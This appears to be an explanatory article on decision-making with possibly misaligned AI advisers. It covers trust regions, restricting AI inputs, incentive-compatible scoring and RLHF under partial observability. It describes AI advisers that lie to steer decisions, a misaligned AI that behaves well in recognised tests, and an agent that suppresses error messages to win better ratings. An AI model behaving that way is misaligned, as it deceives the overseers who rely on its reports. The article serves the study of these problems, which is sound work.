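| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 16% |

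Suppose α is 0.75, the AI reports a 99% chance that the patient is sick, and the interview alone suggests 20%. If the doctor took the AI's report at face value, she would combine the two to get 96% and order tests. With the trust region, she treats the report as 64%, gets a combined probability of 31%, and doesn't order tests. However confident the AI is, she orders tests only if her own evidence puts the chance of sickness at 36% or more.

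The example's assumptions also determine how many correct decisions she makes per 100 patients at α = 0.75:

| Doctor's plan | AI truthful | AI adversarial | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Use the trust region | 80.2 | 66.1 | 76.7 |
| Take every report at face value | 83.3 | 25.0 | 68.8 |

Using the trust region leads to about three fewer correct decisions if the AI is truthful and about 41 more if it is adversarial. If missing a sick patient is worse than ordering a needless test, the region moves upwards, so the clinician accepts more of the high reports and fewer of the low ones.

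Dworczak and Smolin note that hospitals mostly use imaging AI as a second reader or to decide which scans a doctor reads first, and they see their result as an economic rationale for this practice. Hospitals also have a simpler reason for it, since even an aligned system makes mistakes.

### Limiting what the AI sees and how many it selects

The doctor in these examples takes the AI's information as given. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, study a designer, such as a hospital, who can limit that information. Treating a patient scores 1 if the treatment works and −1 if it does not, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. The hospital knows how often treatment works in each age group, but not how any other patient attribute relates to success.

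Checking the AI's claims against known facts is not enough protection. An earlier version of Fudenberg and Liang (2025) illustrates this with an example in which a treatment works for 40 patients in 100. The hospital gives the AI a yes-or-no attribute that 40 patients have and 60 lack, and asks how it relates to treatment success. Suppose the treatment would help exactly the 40 patients who have the attribute.

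| | 40 patients with the attribute | 60 patients without it | Hospital's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | works for all 40 | works for none | |
| Truthful report | works for all 40 | works for none | 40 |
| False report | works for none | works for 40 of the 60 | −60 |

Both reports match the overall success rate and the sizes of the two groups, so the hospital cannot tell which is true. If it believes the false one, it treats all 60 patients without the attribute and helps none of them. Without the AI, it would have treated no one and scored 0.

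In the 2026 model, the hospital fixes the number of patients to treat and lets the AI choose them, instead of asking for a report. If the number is 40, the hospital's score is 40 in the best case and −40 in the worst. The worst case is better than −60 because a misaligned AI cannot influence how many people receive treatment. If the number is 20, the scores are 20 and −20. Lowering the number reduces the possible gain and the possible loss by the same amount, so a hospital that puts more weight on the worst case than on the best still does better without the AI.

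To improve the trade-off, the hospital also has to restrict the AI's inputs. In the model, the hospital can choose attributes that never single out patients whose success rate is below some floor or above some ceiling. Suppose it sets a floor of one third and no ceiling for the same 100 patients, and lets the AI choose ten of them. At best, treatment works for all ten and the hospital scores 10. At worst, the AI chooses ten patients with the lowest success rate the inputs allow. Treatment then works for a third of them and fails for the rest, so the score is −3.3. The hospital can now gain three times as much as it can lose.

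With unrestricted inputs, the hospital should use the AI only if the hospital's weight on the worst case is below one half. If the hospital can choose the floor, the model implies that some use of the AI is worthwhile up to a weight of five sixths, but the AI can then help only 10 patients instead of 40.

The best restriction on the AI's inputs is one-sided. When treatment usually fails, without the AI the hospital would treat nobody, so the AI is useful for finding the patients who would benefit. Fudenberg and Liang show that the hospital should then allow inputs that clearly identify those patients and may want to restrict inputs that identify who would be harmed. When treatment usually works, the AI is useful for finding people to leave untreated, so the hospital may instead want to restrict inputs that identify who would benefit.

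They also find that a cautious designer should rely on the AI only in groups whose success rate is close to one half. In their example, treatment works for 4/9 of patients aged 18–39, 7/10 of those aged 40–75 and 1/10 of those over 75. The model implies that, as the designer puts more weight on the worst case, it stops using the AI for the oldest group at a weight of about 0.56, for the middle group at about 0.71 and for the youngest at about 0.9. A floor cannot be higher than the group's average success rate. In the youngest group, it can be high enough that treating even the worst choice of patients does almost as much good as harm, but in the oldest group, a misaligned AI can always find patients of whom at least nine in ten would be harmed.

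The floor is the hardest part to put into practice. The hospital would have to know that patients with any given value of an attribute have a success rate of at least one third, while knowing nothing else about how the attribute relates to success. Fudenberg and Liang assume a rich supply of possible inputs and mention coarser variables and privacy techniques as ways to make inputs less informative. They leave open how to derive the bounds from real data.

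### How the two models differ

| | Dworczak and Smolin | Fudenberg and Liang |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | reports probabilities | chooses whom to treat |
| What the person controls | her response to each report | the AI's inputs and the number treated |
| What she knows about the AI's information | how informative it is | only limits on how informative it is |
| Her own evidence | may be private and specific to the case | success rates for each group |
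| Weight on the worst case | the probability of misalignment | a preference of the designer |

Fudenberg and Liang's worst case is also more pessimistic, because it assumes that both the unknown facts and the AI's behaviour are as bad as possible. A misaligned AI can do great harm only if it can tell from the data who would be harmed, and the worst case assumes that it can, as far as the limits on inputs allow. Fudenberg and Liang suggest that later work should separate unfavourable facts from bad AI behaviour.

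Both models give a reason to tell an AI less when it may be misaligned. Dworczak and Smolin note that their decision maker would never do better by disclosing her private evidence, since she can combine it with the AI's report herself. But in Fudenberg and Liang's model, the AI makes the selection, so withholding data also makes a truthful AI less useful.

### What the worst case costs

Under the worst-case rule, the first doctor should ignore her AI when α = 0.6. This is the right choice if a misaligned AI would reverse its advice on every scan, because following the AI would then give her an average of 60 correct decisions instead of 70. The table gives her average for milder forms of misalignment.

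| What the AI does when misaligned | Correct decisions if she follows it |
|---|---|
| Reverses every scan | 60 |
| Recommends treatment for everyone | 72 |
| Gets one patient in ten wrong | 96 |

In the mildest case, she makes 26 fewer correct decisions per 100 patients because of her caution. The second row is the same problem as the case where the AI is only partly bound to an honest published rule, so the threshold is again 4/7.

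The triage doctor loses much less by being equally cautious because she can use part of the AI's information. The first doctor could do something similar if she had a third option, such as a biopsy that settles whether a patient is sick. Suppose each biopsy is as bad as a third of a wrong decision. At α = 0.6, she can order a biopsy when the AI recommends treatment and do nothing otherwise. After subtracting the burden of the biopsies, this is worth 90 correct decisions if the AI is truthful and 46.7 if it is adversarial, for a guaranteed average of 72.7. That is better than ignoring the AI and better than the 66.7 from ordering a biopsy for everyone. Dworczak and Smolin recommend this kind of safeguard, in which unusually aggressive recommendations lead to more tests, a second reading or human sign-off.

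The alternative to worst-case reasoning is to estimate what a misaligned system would probably do. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, comparing the expected results of delegating and not delegating. They find that trusting a system with any problem requires almost perfect alignment, but that delegating in a particular context can be worthwhile even if the system is significantly misaligned, because it may be more accurate or have better options available. On this approach, the doctor should follow her AI at α = 0.5 if she expects it to be right for more than 40 patients in 100 when it is misaligned.

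She also has to justify the figure of 40, which she wouldn't need to estimate under the worst-case rule. The worst case is a sensible standard if someone hostile could have tampered with the system or if a mistake would be irreversible. For a chatbot that earns commission, the likely direction of the bias is known, and planning for an adviser that tries to maximize the customer's losses ignores that information. The trust region also doesn't correct small distortions. If an adviser adds five percentage points to every report, the decision maker accepts the inflated figure whenever it falls inside the region, although she could subtract the five points if she knew about them.

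### Where the alignment probability could come from

Dworczak and Smolin's decision maker is very cautious about what a misaligned adviser might do, but she knows the exact probability α that it is aligned. If she knew only that α was between 0.5 and 0.9, she would have to plan for 0.5 to be equally cautious, and the first doctor would ignore her AI.

Experts' general views about AI risk are a poor source for the chance that a particular product reports scans truthfully. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Extinction risk is a different quantity, and the size of his revision suggests that such judgements are unstable.

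Testing the system itself is more promising. Suppose the doctor starts with a probability of alignment of α = 0.5 and believes that a misaligned AI would pass any given test with probability 0.9, independently of the others, while an aligned one would always pass. After n passes, this probability is 1/(1 + 0.9ⁿ), which first exceeds 0.7 after nine tests. But if a misaligned AI can recognise tests and behaves well in all of them, no number of passes should change her estimate.

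*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) addresses possible misalignment by hiding from the AI whether a task is real or a test. According to Fudenberg and Liang's summary, if the AI has imperfect recall and the tester can run enough tests, the tester does as well as if misalignment were not a problem. A misaligned AI either eventually misbehaves in a test or behaves well to avoid detection. In the second case, the tests make its advice usable but don't reveal whether it is aligned.

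The doctor could also learn from what happens to her patients. At α = 0.8, following the AI guarantees her 80 correct decisions in 100 on average, but if one system reads every scan, this could mean an 80% chance that all her decisions are right and a 20% chance that they are all wrong. She could soon tell which from the early results, provided she could find out which patients had needed treatment. Fudenberg and Liang leave this kind of learning to future work, but note that using the AI early provides information about its alignment and risks harming the first patients.

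## Can rewards make an adviser recommend the best action?

If a doctor finds out how her patients fare, she or the hospital can reward the AI for good advice, and she can also revise her trust in it. A reward proportional to how well her patients do gives the AI a reason to recommend the action it believes is best, and a suitable reward formula also gets it to reveal how good that action is. To learn much more than that, she sometimes has to take actions she believes are worse. Rewards work less well if the AI has its own stake in her choice, especially if nobody knows how large that stake is.

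### Scoring a forecast

Rewarding honesty is easy when the forecast cannot affect the event. Suppose an AI reports a probability r of rain tomorrow, and let x be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, gives the AI

1 − (x − r)².

If the AI believes that the probability of rain is q, its expected score is

1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

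Only the last term depends on the report, and the AI loses from it unless r = q. A formula like this, which rewards a report according to the outcome, is a *scoring rule*. The rule is *proper* if an honest report gives the highest expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives a lower one. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) points out that paying an expert $5 whatever the forecast is also proper, but gives the expert no reason to be accurate.

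An honest forecaster that assigns probability q to an event expects to score 1 − q(1 − q). This is close to 1 when the event is nearly certain or nearly impossible, and falls to 0.75 when q is one half. The forecaster scores higher on predictable events, which does no harm as long as it cannot choose the event.

### Why the same score fails for advice

Suppose a doctor has to choose between two treatments. Treatment A works for 10% of patients and treatment B for 60%, but only the AI knows this. The doctor asks the AI to forecast each treatment's chance of success, gives the patient the treatment with the higher forecast, and applies the Brier score to that forecast. She cannot score the forecast for the other treatment because she never sees what it would have done.

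If the AI is honest, she chooses B and the AI's expected score is 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76. If it claims that B works for only 5% of patients, she chooses A. Its forecast for A is honest, so its expected score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. The false forecast for B does not lower its score, because nobody tests it. The lie raises the AI's expected score by 0.15 and lowers the patient's chance of success from 60% to 10%. The AI has no preference for A itself and steers her towards it only because failure is easier to predict.

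The problem also affects *decision markets*, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Experts forecast the result of each option, and the organiser cancels the bets on the options not taken. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever seems more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, but the last expert to forecast believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. He agrees with the wind forecast. Experts earn money by improving the forecast for the chosen option. If he reports his beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind and he earns nothing, because he didn't change that forecast. If he corrects the solar forecast but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and he expects to earn 2/9.

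This failure occurs only when the decision determines what anyone observes. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a score for cases where an outside source reveals the state regardless of the decision. The adviser receives the value that its recommended action would have had in that state, whether or not anyone followed the recommendation. For example, if a later test showed for every patient whether treatment had been necessary, the hospital could give the AI a point for each correct recommendation. When no such test exists, *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests that the decision maker instead score forecasts of some observable *proxy* for the consequences of each action, so that the score no longer depends on her choice.

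### Choosing at random

Without outside evidence, the doctor can still get honest forecasts for both treatments if she sometimes gives the one that looks worse. Chen and colleagues divide the ordinary score by the probability φ(a) with which she chose the action a:

(1/φ(a)) × (ordinary score for the forecast about a).

Suppose she gives the treatment with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other treatment 5% of the time. The AI receives a score for the lower forecast only one time in twenty, but that score is multiplied by twenty. Its expected reward is therefore the same as if she could test both forecasts every time.

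| Reward | Honest forecasts | AI claims that B works for 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score, better-looking treatment always chosen | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Reweighted score, other treatment chosen 5% of the time | 1.67 | 1.37 |

Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare equally for every question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those the assistant is less likely to mark.

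They prove that a decision market can reward honesty about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. With a single expert there are exceptions, but they are too rare to be useful. To meet this condition, the doctor gives one patient in twenty the worse treatment, which means 2.5 fewer successes per 100 patients. If she gave it to one patient in a thousand, there would be only 0.05 fewer successes per 100, but the AI's average score in those rare cases would be 910. A human expert might dislike such a lottery. As Bergemann and colleagues note, rewards for an AI need not cost money, but the AI would probably learn slowly from a training signal this rare.

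She also has to keep her promise to choose at random. Once she has heard honest forecasts, she has every reason to give everyone B, and an AI that predicts this will go back to understating how well B would do. Random choice suits a website comparing page layouts much better than a doctor choosing treatments.

### Paying for results

The doctor can avoid random choice by asking for less. Suppose the AI recommends one treatment and reports only the value m that it expects from that treatment, where a success is worth 1 and a failure 0. She follows the recommendation, observes the value y, and pays

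m × y − m²/2.

If the treatment works with probability q and the AI reports m, its expected reward is m × q − m²/2. This is highest at m = q, where it equals q²/2. The expected reward is 0.18 for recommending B and 0.005 for recommending A, so the AI recommends B and reports 0.6. The expected reward for an honest report is now higher when the treatment is more likely to work, whereas under the Brier score it is higher when the result is easier to predict.

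*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives this formula as an example and interprets it as a sale of shares in the decision maker's project. Each share pays y. The price per share always equals the number of shares the AI already holds, so it rises continuously as the AI buys, and m shares cost m²/2 in total. The AI buys until the price reaches what it expects a share to pay, so its purchase reveals its estimate. Owning shares also gives it an incentive to recommend the best treatment. If the decision maker gave it a fixed number of shares instead, it would still recommend the best treatment but would have no incentive to reveal its estimate.

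Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from degenerate cases, every proper rule for this setting amounts to giving or selling shares. Such a rule can reward the AI for revealing the best action and its expected value, but nothing else about that action's results. For example, a treatment that always brings partial recovery, worth 0.5, has the same expected value as one that cures half of patients and does nothing for the rest. The doctor may want to know which kind the AI is recommending, but any bonus for an accurate answer would give the AI an incentive to favour treatments with predictable results. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, the best action leads to one of several equally likely outcomes, while a bad action always leads to the same outcome. With ten outcomes, a version of the Brier score gives an honest expert 0.1 for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the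 bad one.

The AI can also earn a reward for forecasting evidence that the doctor will see regardless of what it recommends, such as the result of a blood test she has already ordered. She can then ask for a recommendation for each possible result.

Chen and colleagues find that suitable rewards can make an adviser recommend the best action to any decision maker who maximises expected value, but not to one who would rather choose between two actions at random than take the better one. Othman and Sandholm had earlier studied the case with two outcomes, "good" and "bad". Their rule makes the adviser name the best action and forecast its result accurately, though the forecasts for the other actions may be false.

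A share is a poor way to find out which advisers are useful. The AI expects 0.18 for recommending B even if the doctor would have chosen B anyway. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead rewards advisers through competition with each other, which removes the need for random choice.

### An adviser with its own stake

The schemes above assume that the AI cares only about its reward. Suppose it also gains 0.3 whenever the doctor uses treatment A, because its vendor sells A. If she rewards it with s for each success, it recommends A unless B's success rate is higher by more than 0.3/s. At s = 1, it would recommend A even if B worked for 25 more patients in 100. At s = 3, it would recommend A over a better B only if B worked for no more than 10 more patients in 100. Raising s therefore limits the harm, but the AI can still recommend the worse treatment when the two success rates are close.

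Another approach is to pay the AI for what it gives up. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies such *compensation rules* for an expert who cares which decision his forecast leads to, where the decision does not affect the event he forecasts. The doctor would pay the AI 0.3 each time she uses B. The AI would then be indifferent between the treatments, so any positive share of her results would make it recommend the better one. But she has to know how much the AI gains from A. If it gained only 0.1 and she still paid it 0.3 for B, it would favour B.

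### Contracts that the adviser proposes

In these examples the doctor sets the terms, but a company selling advice usually sets its own. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies an adviser that offers a contract specifying a recommendation rule and the share c of the decision maker's reward that the adviser will keep. The decision maker can accept the contract or act without advice.

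Both sides in the experiments are simple learning programs, not language models. In the first experiment, a professor writes letters to a recruiter about students, one third of whom are strong. The recruiter gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one. The professor gains 1 from every hire. This is the doctor's problem with different numbers, and without a contract the professor does best by recommending every strong student and half of the weak ones.

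Sreenivas and Larson ran 100 trials of 200,000 interactions each, in which the professor fixed a rule for 50 interactions at a time and the recruiter could see it. The professor program soon settled on two rules. One recommended every strong student and 45% of the weak ones, while the other recommended only weak students, 55% of them, which conveys the same information with the letters' meanings reversed. The professor earned an average of 0.54 per student and the recruiter 0.06, compared with 0.67 and 0 in theory. The professor may have stopped at 45% because the recruiter has nothing to gain from hiring when exactly half of the weak students are recommended.

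Adding contracts increased the adviser's earnings, but the adviser took much of the decision maker's gain. It also charged more when she could observe little herself. In the theory, the adviser's share works like the medical AI's penalty for needless treatment. The share has no effect on the adviser's honesty until it reaches a threshold, above which the adviser is completely honest.

In the example of the letters, a weak hire raises the professor's payoff by 1 and lowers the recruiter's by 1, and the professor bears a share c of the recruiter's loss. The professor therefore still wants weak students hired at any share below 100%, so a contract with such a share cannot make the professor honest. If a weak hire instead lowers the recruiter's payoff by 3, the threshold falls to one third, and the professor no longer wants weak students hired when c is above it. The table gives the results for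 90 students, 30 of them strong.

| Contract | Students hired | Professor's gain | Recruiter's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 strong, 10 weak | 40 | 0 |
| Share just above one third | 30 strong | about 40 | about 20 |
| Share of 90% | 30 strong | 57 | 3 |

The recruiter would accept even the last contract, because without advice she hires nobody. Both contracts make the letters honest, but the recruiter gains much only if she can influence the price.

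### Agents with unknown goals and abilities

Bergemann and colleagues drop the assumption that the designer knows the AI's stake. Their AI acts as well as advises, and the designer does not know its type (its preferences, beliefs and capabilities). The AI reports a type, and the designer's scheme prescribes what the AI should do in each situation. The AI then observes its information and acts. Its total payoff is its own utility plus a reward that can depend on its report, its action and the state.

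A revelation principle holds in this setting. The designer can achieve any equilibrium outcome of a reward scheme with a scheme in which the AI does best to report its type honestly and then follow the strategy prescribed for that type. To build the new scheme, the designer prescribes to each type the strategy it used in the original one. If a type could gain by lying or disobeying under the new scheme, it could have gained in the same way under the original, which would not then have been in equilibrium.

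Rewards must deter the AI from lying, from disobeying, and from lying and then disobeying, which Bergemann and colleagues call a *double deviation*. A scheme that deters an obedient AI from lying and an honest AI from disobeying may still fail to deter an AI from doing both.

The insurance example shows how this happens. Suppose the chatbot now buys the policy itself. The right amount of cover, ω, is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the chatbot wants ω + b. If the customer knows b, she can correct the bias with a charge of 2b for each unit of cover, which the chatbot pays out of its reward. The chatbot then chooses the amount a that maximises

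−(a − ω − b)² − 2ba,

and the answer is a = ω. Apart from a fixed bonus or fee, no other charge makes it buy exactly the right amount for every ω.

Now suppose the bias is either 0.1 or 0.3 and only the chatbot knows which. The customer asks the chatbot, then charges it 0.2 per unit if it reports 0.1 and 0.6 per unit if it reports 0.3. She adds a bonus k for reporting 0.3 to make the higher charge acceptable to the chatbot. The table gives the chatbot's average payoff for each combination of report and behaviour.

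| True bias | Reports 0.1, obeys | Reports 0.1, buys what suits it | Reports 0.3, obeys | Reports 0.3, buys what suits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.31 + k | −0.27 + k |
| 0.3 | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.39 + k | −0.39 + k |

If the chatbot always obeyed, a bonus of 0.2 would leave both types willing to be honest. But the more biased type can report 0.1, pay the lower charge and buy 0.2 too much, so it is honest only if k is at least 0.24. The less biased type can report 0.3, collect the bonus and buy 0.2 too little, so it is honest only if k is at most 0.16. No bonus satisfies both. (Forbidding amounts below 0 or above 1 changes these figures only slightly.)

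### Which behaviour rewards can induce

Bergemann and colleagues give a general test for schemes whose rewards depend on the report and the action but not on the state. It has two parts. For obedience, take any cycle of signals s₁, s₂, …, s_K that the AI might observe, returning to s₁ at the end. Let a(s) be the action prescribed after signal s and U(a, s) the AI's own expected utility. The prescribed behaviour must satisfy

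Σ_k [U(a(s_k), s_k) − U(a(s_{k+1}), s_k)] ≥ 0.

The AI must not gain in total if each signal leads to the action meant for the next one, and the last signal leads to the action meant for the first. Rewards cannot change this total gain, because the same actions, and so the same rewards, appear before and after the swap.

For two values of ω in the insurance example, the sum is 2(ω₂ − ω₁)(a₂ − a₁). It is nonnegative only if the chatbot never buys less insurance when the customer needs more. The bias doesn't appear in this condition, so a known bias, however large, doesn't stop rewards from making the chatbot recommend the best action.

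The test for honesty has the same form, but the cycle runs through types, and U is replaced by the best average payoff that each type can get after each report, including by disobeying. In the table, with k = 0, the two honest payoffs add up to −0.50 and the best payoffs from exchanging reports add up to −0.42, so the exchange gains 0.08 and the test fails. A bonus cannot help because it would add k to both totals.

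The honesty test includes only lies that a type can tell. Bergemann and colleagues assume that an AI can hide a capability but cannot fake one. For example, a system that can write working code in three languages can pretend to know fewer, but not more. This makes honesty easier to reward. If the chatbot with a bias of 0.3 had a capability that the other type lacked, the customer could require a demonstration before accepting a report of 0.3. The less biased type could no longer tell that lie, so a bonus of 0.24 would make both types honest, and both would buy the right amount. If the less biased type were the more capable one, the customer could ask it for a demonstration instead and would need no bonus.

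Observing the state also makes the designer's task easier. If she later learns the state ω and sees what the AI bought, she can set a separate reward for each combination of action and state and get exactly what she wants. If she learns the state but cannot see the action, she can reward accurate reports about the state, as with the Brier score, but doing so reveals nothing about the AI's preferences.

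### One limit for every type

When the customer can only permit or forbid amounts, Bergemann and colleagues find that asking about the bias is useless. She would like a lower cap on cover for a more biased chatbot, but that chatbot would then claim to be less biased. They prove that a single cap for all types does at least as well as any menu of permitted amounts, provided the biases are not too large. The best cap is

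1 − √(mean bias² + variance of the bias).

If biases of 0.1 and 0.3 are equally likely, the cap is about 0.78. A flat charge can do better still if she can adjust the rewards finely. A charge of 0.4 per unit corrects the average bias of 0.2, so the less biased chatbot buys 0.1 too little and the more biased one buys 0.1 too much.

| How the customer controls the purchase | Average squared error |
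|---|---|
| She buys 0.5 without the AI | 0.083 |
| The AI buys what it likes | 0.050 |
| The AI buys what it likes up to 0.78 | 0.033 |
| The AI pays a charge of 0.4 per unit | 0.010 |

Under the best cap, greater uncertainty about the bias lowers the customer's error if the possible biases are spread evenly around an average above one third. The cap limits the more biased systems but still lets the less biased ones give useful recommendations. The effect can be small. The error is 0.0747 when the bias is known to be 0.4, and 0.0726 when it is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5.

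### Does a trained model pursue its reward?

Rewards during training change how a model behaves, but the trained model may pursue something that usually went along with the reward instead of the reward itself.

Bergemann and colleagues accept that the preferences a model acquires in training are often opaque, but argue that models still optimise for something. They say the designer should therefore treat the goal as unknown and choose a scheme that allows for this. They compare the designer to an auctioneer, who can raise money without understanding how the bidders' brains work. They also argue that a system can respond to incentives without understanding them. If developers retrain systems whose misconduct they detect, the behaviour that survives will tend to be the kind that escapes detection.

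The reply deals with uncertainty about the system's goals, but not about how it responds to rewards. In the model, the AI adds the designer's reward to its own utility at full weight. If the insurance chatbot gives the charge of 0.4 only half that weight, the customer's average squared error doubles to 0.02, and if it ignores the charge, the error rises to 0.05. The charge does better than the cap only if the chatbot gives it at least about a quarter of full weight.

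The cap works whatever this weight is, because software can refuse a larger purchase even if the chatbot recommends it. The effect of paying an adviser a share of the results does depend on the weight, so developers would have to train the model on results and then check that it pursues them. Where results are hard to observe, developers often train on people's ratings of the advice instead.

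## What does an adviser learn from the approval of people who cannot see the state?

An adviser trained on the approval of people who cannot see the state learns to recommend what looks good to them. Suppose a medical AI starts training with no preference for treatment. During training, the doctor follows its recommendations and approves of each one if the patient is well a month later. Treatment cures sick patients and does healthy ones no visible harm, while untreated sick patients get worse. As before, 30 patients in 100 are sick, but the AI now misses 3 of them when it reads the scans.

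| What the AI recommends | Recommendations the doctor approves | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| What the scan seems to show | 97 | 97 |
| Treatment for everyone | 100 | 30 |

Recommending treatment for everyone earns more approval, so training pushes the AI towards it. The AI ends up with the goal it was assumed to have in the earlier examples.

### How ratings become a goal

Developers commonly train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two outputs at a time and choose the one they prefer. The developer fits a *reward model*, a program that scores outputs to predict these choices, and then adjusts the AI until its outputs score highly.

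The theory usually assumes that raters choose the better output more often the larger the difference in value. If G(s) is the true value of everything that happens in a sequence of events s, the probability that a rater prefers s to s′ is

1 / (1 + e^(−β[G(s) − G(s′)])),

where β measures how reliably she picks the better one. With enough comparisons, the developer can work backwards from these probabilities to the differences in value. That is all the training needs, provided the rater sees everything that happened.

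Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when she doesn't. In their model, the AI sees the full state at every step, but the rater sees only an observation O(s), and different sequences can produce the same one. She has a belief B(s′ | o), which is the probability she gives to sequence s′ after observing o, and she compares outputs by their expected value under that belief. If the developer's software assumes that she saw everything, it gives each sequence the value

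G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′).

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the average of G over the sequences that π produces. The developer wants to maximise J, but RLHF maximises J_obs(π), the average of G_obs, which measures how good the AI's work looks.

The doctor's comparison of policies depends on how likely she thinks it is that a patient who recovered after treatment had needed it. In the table, she puts this probability at 1. If she put it at 0.9, following the scan would look better to her than treating everyone, by about 94 to 90. If she knew the AI's policy exactly and updated by Bayes' rule, J_obs would equal J for every policy. She would know, for example, that an AI recommending treatment for everyone was right for only 30 patients in 100. Persuasion theory assumes that the decision maker knows the adviser's rule, but raters in RLHF rarely do.

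### A hidden error message

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The rater sees only the log. The agent can attempt the second installation normally, in which case the log shows any failure, or add a command that suppresses error messages. The outcomes have these values:

| Outcome | True value |
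|---|---|
| Drivers installed, CUDA not attempted | 1 |
| Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error in the log | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 |

A log that ends after the drivers could mean that the agent stopped there or that it hid a failure. If the rater thinks these are equally likely, the log is worth (1 − 5)/2 = −2 to her. A visible failure is worth −4, so the agent gets a better rating by hiding it. Suppose the installation works half the time:

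| Policy | True value, J | Value to the rater, J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Attempt CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attempt CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects the policy that hides errors. It would select honest logging only if the rater believed the chance of a hidden failure was above 5/6.

Her suspicion can also make the agent's choice worse. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten and she puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90%. The agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1, but she values the resulting log at only 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −4.4. Attempting the installation with full logging is worth −2.5, and she values it correctly because the log would show any failure. Training therefore selects the attempt, even though it will probably fail.

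Lang and colleagues trained reward models on simulated raters' choices. In this example, the trained agent switched between hiding and logging errors exactly where the theory predicted.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

To define these two failures, Lang and colleagues measure how wrong the rater is about each sequence. The overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Write E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) for the averages of these errors under a policy π. Compared with a reference policy π_ref, the policy π shows

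- *deceptive inflation* if E⁺(π) > E⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref);
- *overjustification* if E⁻(π) < E⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref).

An AI that inflates its performance looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more. Overjustifying corrects the rater's low opinion of the AI's work, but makes the work itself worse. Lang and colleagues compare an AI that overjustifies to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

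The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. If a policy π\* is optimal for J but not for J_obs, and a policy π_obs is optimal for J_obs but not for J, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π\*.

The reason is that for every policy,

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

Replacing π\* with π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side must rise. This means that either E⁺ rises or E⁻ falls. A rise in E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification. In the example with equal odds, hiding errors raises E⁺ from 0 to 1.5. In the example with the suspicious rater, the needless attempt lowers E⁻ from 5.4 to 0.

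The theorem does not apply when the policy that training selects is also truly optimal, so it doesn't show that RLHF always fails. Its definition of deception requires only that the AI earns higher ratings while raters overestimate it more, whether or not the AI intends to deceive them.

### Correcting for what raters believe

A developer who knew the raters' beliefs could account for them when interpreting the raters' choices. Lang and colleagues show when this is enough to recover the true values. Two value functions lead to the same choices if, apart from a constant, the difference between them averages to zero under the rater's beliefs after every possible observation. Lang and colleagues call the set of such differences the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the choices determine the true values up to a constant, which doesn't affect what the AI should do.

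In the CUDA example, the rater's choices are still ambiguous. When the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so her choices reveal only the average value of the two cases. If she thinks the cases are equally likely, her choices fit the true values, which are 11 for both. They fit equally well if success is worth 111 with errors suppressed and −89 without. An AI trained on the second pair of values would suppress errors.

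In another example, the ambiguity disappears. An agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, an add-on for it, which leaves no trace in the log if it succeeds. A log that shows only Python could therefore mean that the agent also installed NumPy, worth 6, or that it stopped after Python, worth 1. The software can work out the value of stopping from logs that are not ambiguous, because the value of a sequence is the sum of the values of its states:

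| Log | Value |
|---|---|
| Python installed, then NumPy failed | 0 |
| NumPy failed without Python | −1 |
| Nothing attempted | 0 |

Subtracting the second value from the first and adding the third gives 0 − (−1) + 0 = 1, the value of installing Python and stopping. If the rater believes that a silent log means success 90% of the time, that log is worth 5.5 to her. The software can then solve 5.5 = 0.9x + 0.1 × 1 to get x = 6, the value of a successful NumPy installation.

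Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four simulated settings where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy. The corrected version chose the right one in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck because ambiguity remained. They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the values.

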